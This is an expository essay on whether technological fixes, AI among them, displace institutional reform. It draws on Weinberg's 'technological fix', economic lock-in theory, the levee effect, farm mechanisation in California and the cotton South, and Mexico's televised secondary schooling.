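# When AI Is Deployed in Place of Institutional Reform, and What That Rules Out

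## Technological fixes, reform and lock-in

A technological fix is a device or system that relieves a social problem while leaving the behaviour and institutions behind it largely unchanged. A guard rail on a mountain road, for example, protects careless drivers without making them careful. Institutional reform is a change in laws, budgets, organisations or rights that alters how a society handles a problem. On the same road, it might be a lower speed limit, with money for police to enforce it. Fixes and reforms can compete for funds and attention, but they can also help each other. People who distrust fixes say that these quick remedies tend to replace slower reforms. Their opponents reply that people in trouble should not have to wait for legislation.

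The dispute over whether technological fixes displace reform is older than the computer, and AI has added new examples. Courts in the United States consult risk scores when deciding who waits for trial in jail. Japanese care homes have tried robots where staff are short, people confide in chatbots where therapists are scarce, and Albania has appointed an AI "minister" to deal with public procurement. In each case, one can name a reform aimed at the same problem. Finding out whether the system makes that reform less likely is much harder than finding out whether the system works, because it requires asking what would have happened without the system.

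### Weinberg's proposal

The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory at a time when Washington's interest was moving from reactors and rockets to poverty, cities and race. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the idea through his letters. Two days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles ended in August 1965, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's special assistant for science. He observed that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather and suggested that the government might use anti-poverty funds, or money from a coming housing bill, to air-condition the slums. He told the chairman of the riot inquiry that this would cost $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings, or about $270 each, but no written reply survives.

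Even in that first letter, Weinberg meant the fix as a stopgap to make riots less likely until "more profound social changes" could take hold. He admitted to a colleague that the approach was "superficial and possibly heartless", but added that it might just work.

Weinberg made the general case a year later in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). He argued that a social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that society finds unacceptable, and solving it means persuading all of them to change. A technical problem requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue the atomic bomb, for example, mobilising the scientists was comparatively simple. Weinberg concluded that it would be worthwhile to turn social problems into technical ones wherever possible. His favourite new example was the intrauterine device, which needs a woman's consent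 only once, whereas the contraceptive pill depends on her motivation every day. In the lecture that preceded the essay, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he reported that India was supplying five million devices a year and hoped to reduce annual births from 20 million to 13 million.

Weinberg's other examples were looser. Cheap computers might improve elementary teaching without anyone having to improve the teachers first. Cigarette filters, which he mentioned in a 1967 letter, were easier to supply than the willpower to stop smoking. The air conditioners for Watts reappear in the essay among the "really fanciful" fixes, but he must have taken them somewhat seriously, since Johnston found that he later lobbied the Johnson administration for air-conditioned public housing.

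The idea is older than Weinberg's name for it. In a shorter article, *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018), Johnston retells a story that Howard Scott, an American technocrat who wanted engineers to run society, liked to tell between the wars. Streetcar passengers kept falling off crowded running boards, and laws, policing and public education had failed to stop them. Then engineers built cars without the outside platforms. The story is a reason to be less suspicious of technological fixes than people now tend to be. If closed doors keep passengers from falling, nothing is lost by not enforcing the by-law better.

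Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He held that a society ultimately needs measures such as the Supreme Court's decision on desegregation, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". But he argued that it would provide time, "the precious commodity that converts violent social revolution into acceptable social evolution". This is the most interesting claim in the essay and the one with the least support. Time helps a reform only if somebody uses it to pursue the reform, and Weinberg gave no reason to think that anybody would once the unrest had subsided.

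His early critics mostly raised different objections. Johnston records that Richard Meier, a chemist turned urban planner whose own work had anticipated the technological fix, objected to Weinberg's plan for farming and industrial complexes around giant nuclear reactors. Meier wrote that earlier schemes of the kind had been "dismal failures" because their planners had neglected laws, customs, education and marketing. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer agreed with Weinberg about safer cars and the polio vaccine, which fit values that people already hold, but thought him naive about poverty. The philosopher Arne Naess argued that a fix looks reasonable largely because somebody has already framed the problem narrowly. Watts illustrates his point. Weinberg's letter named personal discomfort as one of the roots of the riots, and an air conditioner relieves discomfort but does nothing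 about the police.

Weinberg replied that social remedies also have unforeseen side effects, and that they go wrong more often than technical ones because they address the root of the problem. His reply deserves more weight than it usually gets. Anyone who claims that a technological fix displaces a reform should therefore compare the fix with the reform as a real government would have carried it out, including its failures.

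### What can happen to a reform

The tenants of a block of flats want their landlord to repair the leaking roof, and he hands out dehumidifiers. In this analogy, the repair is the institutional reform and the dehumidifiers are the technological fix.

Displacement means that a reform fails, or its backers drop it, because a fix was available. For example, dehumidifiers make the flats under a leaking roof feel dry, so the tenants stop asking for repairs and the roof goes on leaking. Delay means that the fix postpones the reform but leaves it possible. The tenants stop asking for two winters, the mould comes back, and they get their new roof in the third year. Foreclosure means that the reform has become impossible, or so costly that nobody can carry it through. In this case, the water rots the beams over those two winters, and a new roof would now cost more than the building is worth. A complement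 is a fix that makes the reform easier, cheaper or more likely. The dehumidifiers collect ten litres a day, and the tenants report that figure to the housing inspector.

Road safety is the standard example of technology and reform complementing each other. Deaths per mile driven have fallen to 7% of their 1923 rate, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021), which attributes the fall to safety glass, seat belts, airbags and better highways, and to laws that made belts, airbags and inspections compulsory. The laws depended on the technology, since legislatures could not have required seat belts before they existed.

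Displacement is hard to establish because the fix must be the reason the reform didn't happen. If the landlord was never going to repair the roof, the dehumidifiers displaced nothing, and the tenants are drier than they would have been. A fix can also have no effect on a reform's prospects. In the short run, delay and displacement look the same to the tenants. They differ later in how much has come to depend on the fix.

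### Why some choices are costly to undo

Lock-in is a state that is hard to leave because investments, skills, habits and interests have formed around it. Economists explain it by increasing returns: the more people have adopted something, the more the next person gains by adopting it. The economist Brian Arthur (1989) gave the classic model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. He showed that an economy with increasing returns can settle on a technology that is not the most efficient one, that nobody could have predicted, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge.

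A small example from Arthur's work, reproduced in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, illustrates the mechanism. People arrive one after another and choose between two techniques. Each person's payoff depends on how many earlier arrivals chose the same technique.

| Earlier adopters of the same technique | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technique A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from technique B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

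The first person chooses A because it yields 10 and B yields only 4. Everyone after does the same. Once ninety people have chosen A, it yields 19, while B still yields 4. If all ninety had chosen B instead, it would now yield 31. Each person chose sensibly given what they stood to gain. Switching has also become harder. At the start, twenty people would have had to choose B at a loss before it yielded as much as A, but after ninety adoptions of A, fifty would have to do so.

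Many fixes resemble A because they work as soon as they are introduced, while many reforms resemble B because they bring little benefit until there are offices, trained staff, case law and a public that knows how to use them. Arthur's model does not prove this analogy, but the analogy explains why a series of sensible short-term choices could leave a society with the worse option.

Arthur named four sources of increasing returns: large set-up costs, learning through use, the advantage of doing what others do, and the expectation that others will keep doing it. The economic historian Paul David, the other founder of this line of work, stressed parts that have to fit together and investments that are hard to recover. Railway track is an example of both. The standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Puffert writes that most engineers since then have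 preferred a wider gauge. Yet over half of the world's railway routes use the standard one, because new track and trains must work with those already in use.

David's more famous case, the QWERTY keyboard, is shakier. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the typing experiments and concluded that the rival Dvorak layout was at most 2 to 6% faster, hardly enough to pay for retraining. They also argued that foresight and the profit motive should break bad lock-ins. If B is better in the long run, its owner can sell it below cost to the first twenty customers and recover the money afterwards. Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee which technique will turn out better.

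In politics the objection has less force. The political scientist Paul Pierson pointed out in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that nobody can patent a new institution or raise venture capital against its future benefits, so B has no owner to subsidise it through its early years. He also gave other reasons to expect lock-in in politics. A political effort usually succeeds only if many others join, so people back what they expect others to back. Laws bind those who dislike them, and leaving is seldom an option. Groups in power can rewrite the rules in their own favour, and a small advantage can grow into a large one. Results are hard to interpret, which makes errors hard to correct. Politicians tend to think in the short term, and most constitutions make change harder than inaction.

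The order of events strongly affects the outcome of such a process. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The mix could settle almost anywhere, and the first few draws largely decide where, because by the thousandth draw one more ball hardly changes it. Similarly, a fix that arrives before a reform may become entrenched, but a reform that is adopted first is also hard to remove, so a delay of a few years at an early stage may do more harm than a longer one later.

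### The levee effect

In flood defence, for example, a town on a river can forbid building on the floodplain or put up a levee, an embankment that keeps the river out. The levee makes the land behind it feel safe, so people build there, which geographers and economists call the levee effect. This makes it harder to restrict building later, because there are now homeowners, mortgages and a local tax base behind the levee. If a flood does top the levee, it also does more damage than it would have without the extra building.

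In *A Flood of Construction*, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) compared house building before and after new levees went up with building in areas that had no levee protection. They found that levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but weakened with time.

People may even build before there is a levee, because they expect one. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this in 1977, in a passage that Ouazad and Kahn (2025) quote at the start of *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*. In their example, the government would prefer an empty floodplain. But once houses stand there, it makes sense to protect them, and everyone knows the government will think so. So people build the houses, and the army engineers then build the levees. Only a law against building there, passed beforehand, prevents this.

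Ouazad and Kahn applied the argument to the levees built after the Flood Control Act of 1936. These levees protected about 5% of the land in the United States. House prices behind them rose relative to prices outside, but whether population density rose or fell depended on how the comparison was set up. In their simulations, a levee that wore out completely and was not replaced still shaped its neighbourhood for more than five decades. A simulated government that could not commit to a long-term plan built a much larger levee system than one that could, and three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain. Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, reached a similar result for the city's proposed sea wall. In his model, the wall keeps people on the coast even in the long run, and incentives to settle inland weaken this effect.

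The lock-in is not necessarily permanent. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched thousands of American levees with about seventy years of land-use records. Urban growth on the protected floodplain sped up after a levee was built and outpaced growth in the surrounding county. But the pattern changed over time, and the researchers think regulation may gradually have reversed it. The studies measure building, prices and population, so the claim that a levee makes land-use limits politically harder to impose is an inference from the number of people who would lose by them. The inference is reasonable, but the American record suggests that governments can impose limits anyway.

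### Six routes to displacement, and how to check for them

Levees displace reform mainly by creating property owners who would lose from it. A technological fix could displace reform in at least five other ways.

1. It relieves pressure. The people best able to complain take the fix and fall silent, and those who remain have less influence.
2. It raises false hope. In 1966 Weinberg had little doubt that huge nuclear desalting plants would line many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and a water board that believed him had a reason to put off rationing.
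3. It diverts money. The air conditioners for Watts were to come out of anti-poverty or housing funds.
4. It creates interests that defend it: suppliers, the officials who run it, and users who have arranged their lives around it.
5. It lets skills decay. Once a device does the work, fewer people learn to do it by hand, and a reform that needs such people has to train them first.
6. It removes leverage, the power that a group has because others need its work, votes, taxes or consent. A strike threatens nobody if a machine can do the job.

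The relief of pressure has the best-known theory behind it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). He wanted to explain why the Nigerian railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks. He argued that the customers who would have complained most switched to trucks, while the railway, which had public money, could survive without their fares. A technological fix can offer the same kind of exit. But exit does not always silence people. Hirschman later wrote about East Germany in 1989, where the flight of thousands to the West helped move those who stayed to protest in the streets.

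A plausible route is still no evidence that a particular fix took it. Four questions help to sort one case from another.

Anyone who claims that AI was deployed in place of reform should be able to show that a particular reform was under discussion, by pointing to a bill, a budget request, a lawsuit or an organised campaign. Otherwise they are comparing a real device with an ideal society, and the device will always look worse.

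Votes, surveys and the stated reasons of people who changed sides are all evidence of whether the fix weakened support for that reform. The order of events is not enough to establish this, since a reform that failed after a fix was introduced may already have been losing support.

If the same reform also failed in a neighboring state or country that lacked the fix, the fix was probably not what stopped it. Georgic and Klaiber could compare protected land with unprotected land. Political reforms seldom allow such a clean comparison, and in many cases nobody will know whether the fix was responsible.

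Whether a technological fix has delayed a reform or ruled it out depends on how much harder the reform has become. Estimating this means counting the equipment to scrap, the owners to compensate, the workers to train and the campaign to organise again from nothing. A reform can become much harder and still be possible, as floodplain regulation in the United States seems to have been.

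## Farm machines: tomatoes in California, cotton in the American South

Between the late 1940s and the late 1960s, American growers adopted large numbers of mechanical pickers for cotton and harvesters for the tomatoes used in cans and ketchup. Both machines took over work that had employed many badly paid people, whom Congress had left out of the labour laws of the 1930s. The tomato harvester undercut a reform meant to raise farm wages, while the cotton picker, according to one well-known account, removed an obstacle to the American welfare state.

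### A reform to raise farm wages

Between 1942 and 1964, the bracero programme, named after a Spanish word for a manual labourer, let Mexican labourers work on American farms for a season at a time under agreements between the two governments. At its height, nearly half a million came each year. Opponents believed that braceros held down the pay of American farm workers, and President Kennedy agreed. It seemed obvious that pay would rise without them, and one sociologist told Congress that extending the programme was like "repealing the law of gravity". Kennedy's administration made braceros much more expensive to hire in 1962, and President Johnson's ended the last agreement on 31 December 1964.

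In 1966 the Secretary of Labor reported that the policy had worked, because farm wages had risen in 1965. But they had also risen in states that never had any braceros. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared wages across states, which the Secretary had not done. They used counts from government archives to calculate the share of each state's seasonal farm workers who were Mexican in 1955. The share was above 20% in Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas, and the average state in this group lost about a third of its seasonal workforce when the programme ended. Other states had a few braceros, and 23 had none. If sending braceros home raised wages, wages should have risen fastest in the six states that lost the most workers.

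Farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost braceros than in the states that had none. Between 1964 and 1969 average farm wages rose by about 14% both in the states that had relied on many braceros and in those with few, and by about 21% in the states with none, according to the NBER Digest's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017). In the working-paper version of the study, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) also calculated what standard economics would predict. In a state that lost 30% of its farm workers, wages should have risen by about 12% if growers changed nothing else, and by about 3% if they could buy more equipment of the kind they already used. The wage records were statistically incompatible with both predictions. The number of Americans taking farm jobs did not rise in the states that had lost braceros either.

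The records contain little evidence that the same men came back to the United States illegally. Mexico counted 179,298 braceros leaving in 1964 and 179,535 returning home, and Border Patrol arrests of Mexicans barely rose over the next several years.

Clemens and colleagues attribute the flat wages to growers' ability to switch between harvesting methods. Suppose a valley has 100 fields and 900 workers, and a field takes ten workers to pick by hand or five to harvest with a machine. Growers pick eighty fields by hand and use machines on twenty, employing all 900 workers. If 300 workers leave, growers can switch another sixty fields to machines, and the remaining 600 can harvest the whole crop without growers having to outbid each other for workers. The wage stays at the level where both methods cost a grower the same, because if it rose higher, more growers would buy machines.

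The tomato harvest employed more braceros than any other single task. Harvesters that roughly doubled each worker's output had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers wanted them. Machines harvested about 1% of California's processing tomatoes in 1963 and 95% by 1968, according to de la Peña (2013). Ohio, which had employed almost no braceros, saw no comparable jump. This suggests that growers switched because the bracero programme ended, not because the machine improved, though Ohio is the only other state with figures. States that lost more braceros also mechanised cotton picking and sugar beet thinning faster, but the beet data cover only one year after the programme ended.

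The reform therefore failed in its stated aim, and machines were one reason, though probably not the only one. No machine could harvest asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery or pickling cucumbers, and in the states that lost braceros, production of these crops fell relative to other states and stayed down. Growers there cut output instead of paying enough to attract Americans. Without a harvester, tomato growers might have done the same or moved to Mexico. Pickers would probably have earned somewhat more in the meantime, but nobody knows how much more or for how long.

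### The university's machine and the lawsuit

Growers had a harvester to turn to in 1965 because Jack Hanna, a vegetable breeder, and Coby Lorenzen, a machine designer, had started work on one at the University of California, Davis, in 1949. For about a decade their prototypes crushed the tomatoes, and colleagues laughed at them. They succeeded by redesigning the fruit along with the machine. Hanna stopped breeding for flavour and looked for a thick-skinned tomato that came off its stem easily and survived a drop into a bin. By 1959 they had a fruit and a machine that worked together.

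The machine suited large farms. It cost between $50,000 and $200,000, by de la Peña's figures, and needed flat land with reliable irrigation, so production moved south towards Fresno and onto bigger holdings. Carlisle-Cummins (2015), in *How the Mechanical Tomato Harvester Prompted the Food Movement*, reports that 4,428 of 5,000 tomato growers went out of business within five years of the machine's release, and that an estimated 32,000 farm workers lost their jobs. The job losses are harder to attribute to the machine, because braceros had made up about 80% of the tomato pickers and the change in the law had already sent many of them home. The machine's effect on small growers is clearer, since nothing in the bracero reform required them to close.

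In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, an association of small farmers and farm workers, sued the university. The group based its suit on the Hatch Act of 1887, which provides federal money for agricultural research. It argued that Congress had meant the money to support family farming and that the university was spending it to benefit large growers. The group won at first but lost on appeal, and the case ended in 1989.

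The Project had more success outside the courtroom. The university opened a Small Farm Center in 1979, and a state bill that the Project helped to write in 1985 paid for a research programme on sustainable farming. Runsten and LeVeen (1981) add in *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* that the US Secretary of Agriculture abruptly cancelled federal funds for research on labour-saving machines in the state. The harvester had given the people it harmed a grievance and a reason to organise, rather than quieting demands for reform. But they won these changes more than ten years after machines had taken over the crop, too late for most of the growers and pickers who had lost out.

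### Why California still passed a farm-labour law

In 1975, seven years after machines were harvesting 95% of the tomato crop, California passed the most protective farm-labour law in the country. It would probably not have done so if the harvester had destroyed farm workers' political strength. The Agricultural Labor Relations Act let farm workers choose a union by secret ballot and required growers to bargain with it. If a grower refused to bargain in good faith, a state board could make the grower pay workers the wages they had lost as a result.

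Wells and Villarejo (2004), in *State Structures and Social Movement Strategies*, attribute the Act largely to pressure from the United Farm Workers, which began in 1962 as a community organisation. In their account, the bracero programme had been a major barrier to the union because it supplied growers with cheap workers whom they could easily get deported. So although ending the programme failed to raise wages directly, it helped farm workers to organise. The union struck against grape growers around Delano in 1965 and asked shoppers across the country to boycott their fruit. By the summer of 1970 it had 150 contracts and more than 10,000 members.

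Growers responded by signing contracts with a rival union, the Teamsters, which demanded less of them. A strike in 1973 led to about three thousand arrests and two killings, and the United Farm Workers lost most of its table-grape contracts. By then many people wanted a law, for different reasons. Supermarkets were tired of boycotts, and some counties faced bankruptcy from police overtime and strike trials. Growers hoped to shape the legislation, and the new governor, Jerry Brown, wanted the United Farm Workers' backing for a presidential campaign. His first draft resembled the growers' proposals, and he adopted most of the union's terms only after it publicly attacked him.

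Tomato machines did little to weaken this campaign, which centred on grapes, lettuce and wine. No harvester was available for lettuce, and California's farms as a whole still depended on hired workers. Runsten and LeVeen calculate that the state had one hired farm worker for every 44 acres of cropland in 1970, up from one for every 54 acres in 1935. Growers had mechanised some crops while planting more of those that needed seasonal workers. The Act passed without the tomato pickers, who might have strengthened the union had they kept their jobs.

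The law later disappointed its supporters. By the early 2000s the unionised share of California's farm workforce had fallen below its modest starting level. Many observers blame the political climate. The Act was vulnerable to it, because the governor appointed the board and a single official, the general counsel, decided which complaints went forward. Wells and Villarejo think the first and sharpest decline came from a change in the union's strategy. Farm workers were also easy to replace. None of these explanations depends on the tomato harvester, so the Act's decline is poor evidence that the machine defeated farm-labour reform.

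### The planters' case against welfare

In the cotton South, the machine affected reform mainly through its effect on reform's opponents. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie began developing this argument in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985). They set it out more fully in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (1993) and in a 1999 book.

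Growing cotton by hand took many workers spread over large fields. A planter could not watch them all, and he needed them to stay until the harvest. Planters therefore offered their tenants and labourers credit, medical help and protection from a hostile legal system in addition to wages, and expected loyalty and steady work in return. Alston and Ferrie call this exchange paternalism. It depended on workers having no other source of help. A tenant who expected a federal pension, or who could claim unemployment pay, would have had less reason to keep the landlord happy.

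Planters also had the means to keep such programmes out. Democrats faced little opposition in the South, so southern members served long enough to chair the congressional committees that bills had to pass through. In the 1930s Congress excluded farm workers from old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. In 1943 planters' representatives cut back the Farm Security Administration, an agency that lent money to poor tenants and sought better contracts for them.

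Once cotton planters had mechanical pickers, they needed few workers and were glad to let taxpayers bear the cost of their old promises to the rest. Alston and Ferrie argue that southern congressmen then let welfare programmes expand, in forms that suited them.

International Harvester began commercial production of the picker in April 1948. According to government statistics reported by Clemens and colleagues, machines harvested 8% of the country's upland cotton by 1950 and 78% by 1964. The spread was very uneven. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) estimates what growers in each region could expect to pay for harvesting by machine and by hand. The table gives these estimates in inflation-adjusted cents per pound of cleaned cotton, with the machine cost first.

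| Region | 1949 | 1956 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 / 13.1 | 5.6 / 13.0 | 3.3 / 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta | 9.4 / 11.8 | 8.0 / 10.7 | 5.6 / 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 / 10.7 | 10.8 / 10.0 | 8.0 / 8.5 |

Western growers bought mechanical cotton pickers almost immediately, and planters in the Mississippi Delta followed at a steady pace. In the Southeast, including Georgia, Alabama and the Carolinas, machine picking cost more than hand labour in most years before 1961. Growers there picked nearly all their cotton by hand through the 1950s and then mechanised quickly.

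### Was it the picker or the civil rights movement?

The timing fits the biggest expansion of federal welfare, in the mid-1960s. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, the central law of President Johnson's War on Poverty, is a good test. Bailey and Duquette (2014), in *How Johnson Fought the War on Poverty*, report that southern Democrats voted for it by 60 to 40 in the House and split 11 to 11 in the Senate. The House passed the bill by 226 votes to 185. If those 60 southerners had voted no, it would have failed by a wide margin. The Senate passed it by 61 to 34, so it would have survived there even if all 11 southern Democratic supporters had switched, provided it still got to a vote.

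The votes show that the South no longer stood together against federal help for the poor, but not that the mechanical picker was the reason. The historian J. Morgan Kousser, reviewing the 1999 book for the Independent Institute, pointed out that Congress brought farm workers into Social Security in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before most cotton growers had a picker. If southern members were guarding paternalism, it is hard to see why they gave up an important part of it while the Southeast was still picking by hand.

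Kousser also suspected that planters simply wanted cheap labour and that the theory of loyalty was an unnecessary complication. Whether planters opposed welfare to keep workers loyal or to keep their wages low, a machine that replaced the workers would have weakened their motive for opposing it.

The civil rights movement is a more serious rival explanation. Nearly 40% of black adults in the South had registered to vote even before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and Kousser points out that southern politicians were already adjusting to a changing electorate while liberals in the North were gaining strength. The fight over food stamps, which poor families could exchange for groceries, shows how black votes influenced policy. Ballantyne (2023), in *Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger, and Welfare in the Long 1960s*, found that six of the twenty-two senators from the former Confederacy backed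 a much more generous programme in 1969. One of them, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, had quietly courted black voters the year before, which a theory about planters' labour costs does not explain.

Migration may also have led to mechanisation, rather than the reverse. *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (Jerome, 2020) describes planters in the Mississippi Delta who pursued mechanisation because so many black workers had already left and those who stayed cost more. Migration to northern cities could also have strengthened the demand for welfare by adding black voters in the North. The cotton picker would then look like a cause of the reform when both resulted partly from migration.

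Direct evidence is scarce. Collins, reviewing the 1999 book *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, admired its logic but noted that paternalism is very hard to measure. Bailey and Duquette tried to measure it by the share of a county's farmers who were sharecroppers in 1930, and found that this explained little about where anti-poverty money went within states. But southern states received almost $11 million less on average than northeastern ones between 1965 and 1968, after allowing for their shares of the nation's poor. This fits Alston and Ferrie's suggestion that southern politicians would tolerate the programmes as long as most of the money went elsewhere.

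The most defensible reading is that the mechanical cotton picker weakened planters' opposition to welfare, while the civil rights movement and its northern allies supplied the demand for it. Machines alone would have left planters indifferent, with no reason to write anti-poverty laws. It is unknown how long their opposition could have lasted if the South had still picked cotton by hand, but the early extensions of Social Security suggest that it was already weakening.

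### The people who left the fields

Southern landowners began evicting tenants well before the mechanical picker arrived. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to leave cropland idle to raise prices. Yelnosky (2023) writes that evictions began that winter and that landowners spent some of the money on tractors. Millions more people left the cotton fields after the Second World War, and economists have argued over whether machines pushed them out or factory wages drew them away. One earlier study attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to better pay in manufacturing.

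Grove and Heinicke doubt this because real picking wages fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964. If factories had been drawing pickers away faster than planters stopped needing them, those wages should have risen. Their estimates attribute the decline in hand picking mainly to machines and to federal programmes that reduced cotton acreage. Mae Bertha Carter, whom they quote, left soon after the mechanical pickers arrived: "That was the time we was told to leave the farm."

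Many black families went to northern cities, where segregation was increasing and schools, jobs and housing were already poor. Others stayed in the South without work. Congress had helped pay for the change by doubling funds for agricultural research in 1946, partly to mechanise cotton, but the federal government rejected petitions to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move. The people who most needed that reform could no longer press for it by threatening not to pick the crop.

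Their weakness also shaped the welfare they got. Ballantyne writes that southern politicians accepted its expansion provided local officials kept control of the benefits, and that in many places whites used this control to drive out black labourers by denying them jobs and food. Even the moderate senators who fought for food stamps opposed a guaranteed income and supported tying aid to low-paid work.

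Whether a machine helps or harms a reform therefore depends on whose position it weakens. The cotton picker gave cotton growers one less reason to oppose welfare while a strong movement was demanding it, though it also left farm workers less able to bargain over the terms. The tomato harvester eliminated jobs held by the reform's natural supporters in one crop, but the farm workers' union drew its strength from other crops and from shoppers in distant cities. If growers had been able to buy a harvester for grapes and lettuce in 1965, the union might have collapsed before the Act was drafted.

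## Televised lessons in place of teachers: Mexico and El Salvador

In 1968 Mexico began broadcasting secondary-school lessons to villages, most of which had no secondary teachers to replace. The tomato harvester and the cotton picker, by contrast, took over work that people were already doing. The Mexican system, Telesecundaria, now teaches about a fifth of the country's pupils aged roughly 12 to 15. Around 1968, El Salvador also put televisions into secondary schools, but these schools did have teachers, and the country later abandoned the system. In December 2025 El Salvador agreed with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to bring the chatbot Grok into its public schools.

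### One teacher and a television

A telesecundaria is a small school where pupils watch each subject explained on television and then do exercises with a teacher in the room. Each subject gets about an hour. In mathematics, for example, the class watches a recorded lesson for 15 minutes, and then the teacher spends 35 minutes answering questions and helping pupils work through a printed guide. The same teacher stays for the next subject, history, which a different presenter explains on screen. In an ordinary Mexican secondary school, the class would have six to eight specialist teachers.

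*The Marginal Returns to Distance Education* (Borghesan and Vasey, 2024) reports that a fifteen-minute lesson took about twenty days to produce and cost $30,000 to $50,000. This is expensive for one lesson, but the cost per pupil is very low when the lesson is shown across a whole country. If 400,000 pupils watch a $40,000 lesson, it costs ten cents per pupil.

Mexico's government chose television because it lacked both the money for ordinary rural schools and qualified teachers willing to work in them. *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations* (Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, 2025) reports that 37% of the children who finished primary school in 1965 could not enrol in a secondary school, and that 41% of Mexicans lived in communities of fewer than 2,500 people in 1970. An ordinary secondary school has nearly 400 pupils and 22 teachers on average, far more than most of these communities could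 supply.

The obvious alternative was to train more teachers and post them to villages. Many poorer countries have since tried this with bonuses and housing subsidies, but Fabregas and Navarro-Sola note that these efforts have not closed the gap at current levels of spending. Mexico might have done better by spending more. Even so, the fair comparison for televised lessons is a slow and incomplete programme of rural postings, not a full set of specialists in every village.

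In 1968, 650 communities applied for a telesecundaria and the government approved 304. Villagers had to supply the room, the furniture and the television, and some classes met in sacristies or bedrooms. The states took over in the early 1980s, and the number of schools jumped from 694 to 3,279 in 1981. Another expansion followed in 1993, when a constitutional amendment made lower secondary school compulsory and required governments to provide every child a place. By 2016 telesecundarias made up 48% of the country's lower secondary schools and had 1.4 million pupils, or 21% of the total. Their share of pupils has changed little since.

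### Was it better than no school?

In *Secondary School Expansion through Televised Lessons*, Navarro-Sola (2019) estimated that ten more pupils enrolled for every additional telesecundaria per 50 children. Her later joint study with Raissa Fabregas follows the pupils into adulthood.

The study relies on the fact that telesecundarias reached different municipalities in different years. Suppose a municipality opened several in 1990. A 17-year-old girl was too old to benefit, but her ten-year-old sister could attend. If the younger sister earned more as an adult, the school might be the reason, or the economy might have improved. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola therefore compared the gap between older and younger people in such places with the same gap in places that had few telesecundarias, using 2010 census data for 2,325 municipalities.

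Where telesecundarias became common, the share of people who finished lower secondary school rose by 8 percentage points, from a base of 63%. People there completed 0.4 more years of schooling on average. They earned about 365 pesos (roughly $30, or 12%) more a month, and their hourly pay was 8% higher. These averages include people who did not attend a telesecundaria, so the effect on pupils was probably larger. The schools did not raise the share who finished upper secondary school, perhaps because few of these places had one.

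The main weakness is that the census recorded where adults lived in 2010, not where they had gone to school. If the most ambitious pupils had moved to the cities, the study would have counted them in the wrong place. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola checked this with a survey that recorded where people had lived at fourteen. They found a similar effect on graduation and only a small effect on moving away, so migration is unlikely to explain the results.

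They also used enrolment records from the 1990s to estimate where the pupils would otherwise have gone. Roughly two-thirds would not have enrolled in secondary school at all, so for them a telesecundaria was clearly better. Up to a third might otherwise have attended ordinary schools, though this estimate is imprecise.

### How it compared with an ordinary school

Test scores at telesecundarias are surprisingly good. Children bound for these schools left primary school 47 points behind other pupils in mathematics, on a test designed so that about two-thirds of pupils score between 400 and 600. By ninth grade they were 28 points ahead. In Spanish they went from 51 points behind to 8 behind.

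Families choose between schools, so the two groups may have differed in ways not reflected in their scores. Borghesan and Vasey therefore compared 122,689 pupils who lived at different distances from the two kinds of school. They assumed a few extra kilometres affect which school a child attends but not how well the child learns there. On this estimate, one year at a telesecundaria raised pupils' scores by 27.5 points in mathematics and 17.3 in Spanish, compared with a year at an ordinary school. It also made them 7 percentage points more likely to be in school in ninth grade.

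The comparison leaves out pupils without both kinds of school within 15 kilometres, so it omits the remote villages for which Mexico designed the system. The broadcasts also came with a teacher, a reference book and a workbook, and the gain could have come from any of them.

Fabregas and Navarro-Sola's figures on schooling and earnings are less favorable to televised lessons. The last two rows of the table give the estimated effect of one additional school for every 50 children.

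| | Telesecundaria | Ordinary school |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of pupils | 76 | 385 to 404 |
| Teachers per class | 1 | 6 to 8 |
| Cost per pupil, relative to an ordinary school | about half | 1 |
| Extra years of schooling | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| Extra monthly income as an adult, in pesos | 468 | 1,046 |

Ordinary schools seem to have done more for their areas, but they were mostly in towns, where pupils could go on to upper secondary school and find better-paid work. The income gain for each extra year of schooling was about the same for both kinds of school. A village given an ordinary school instead of a telesecundaria would probably have gained less than the right-hand column suggests.

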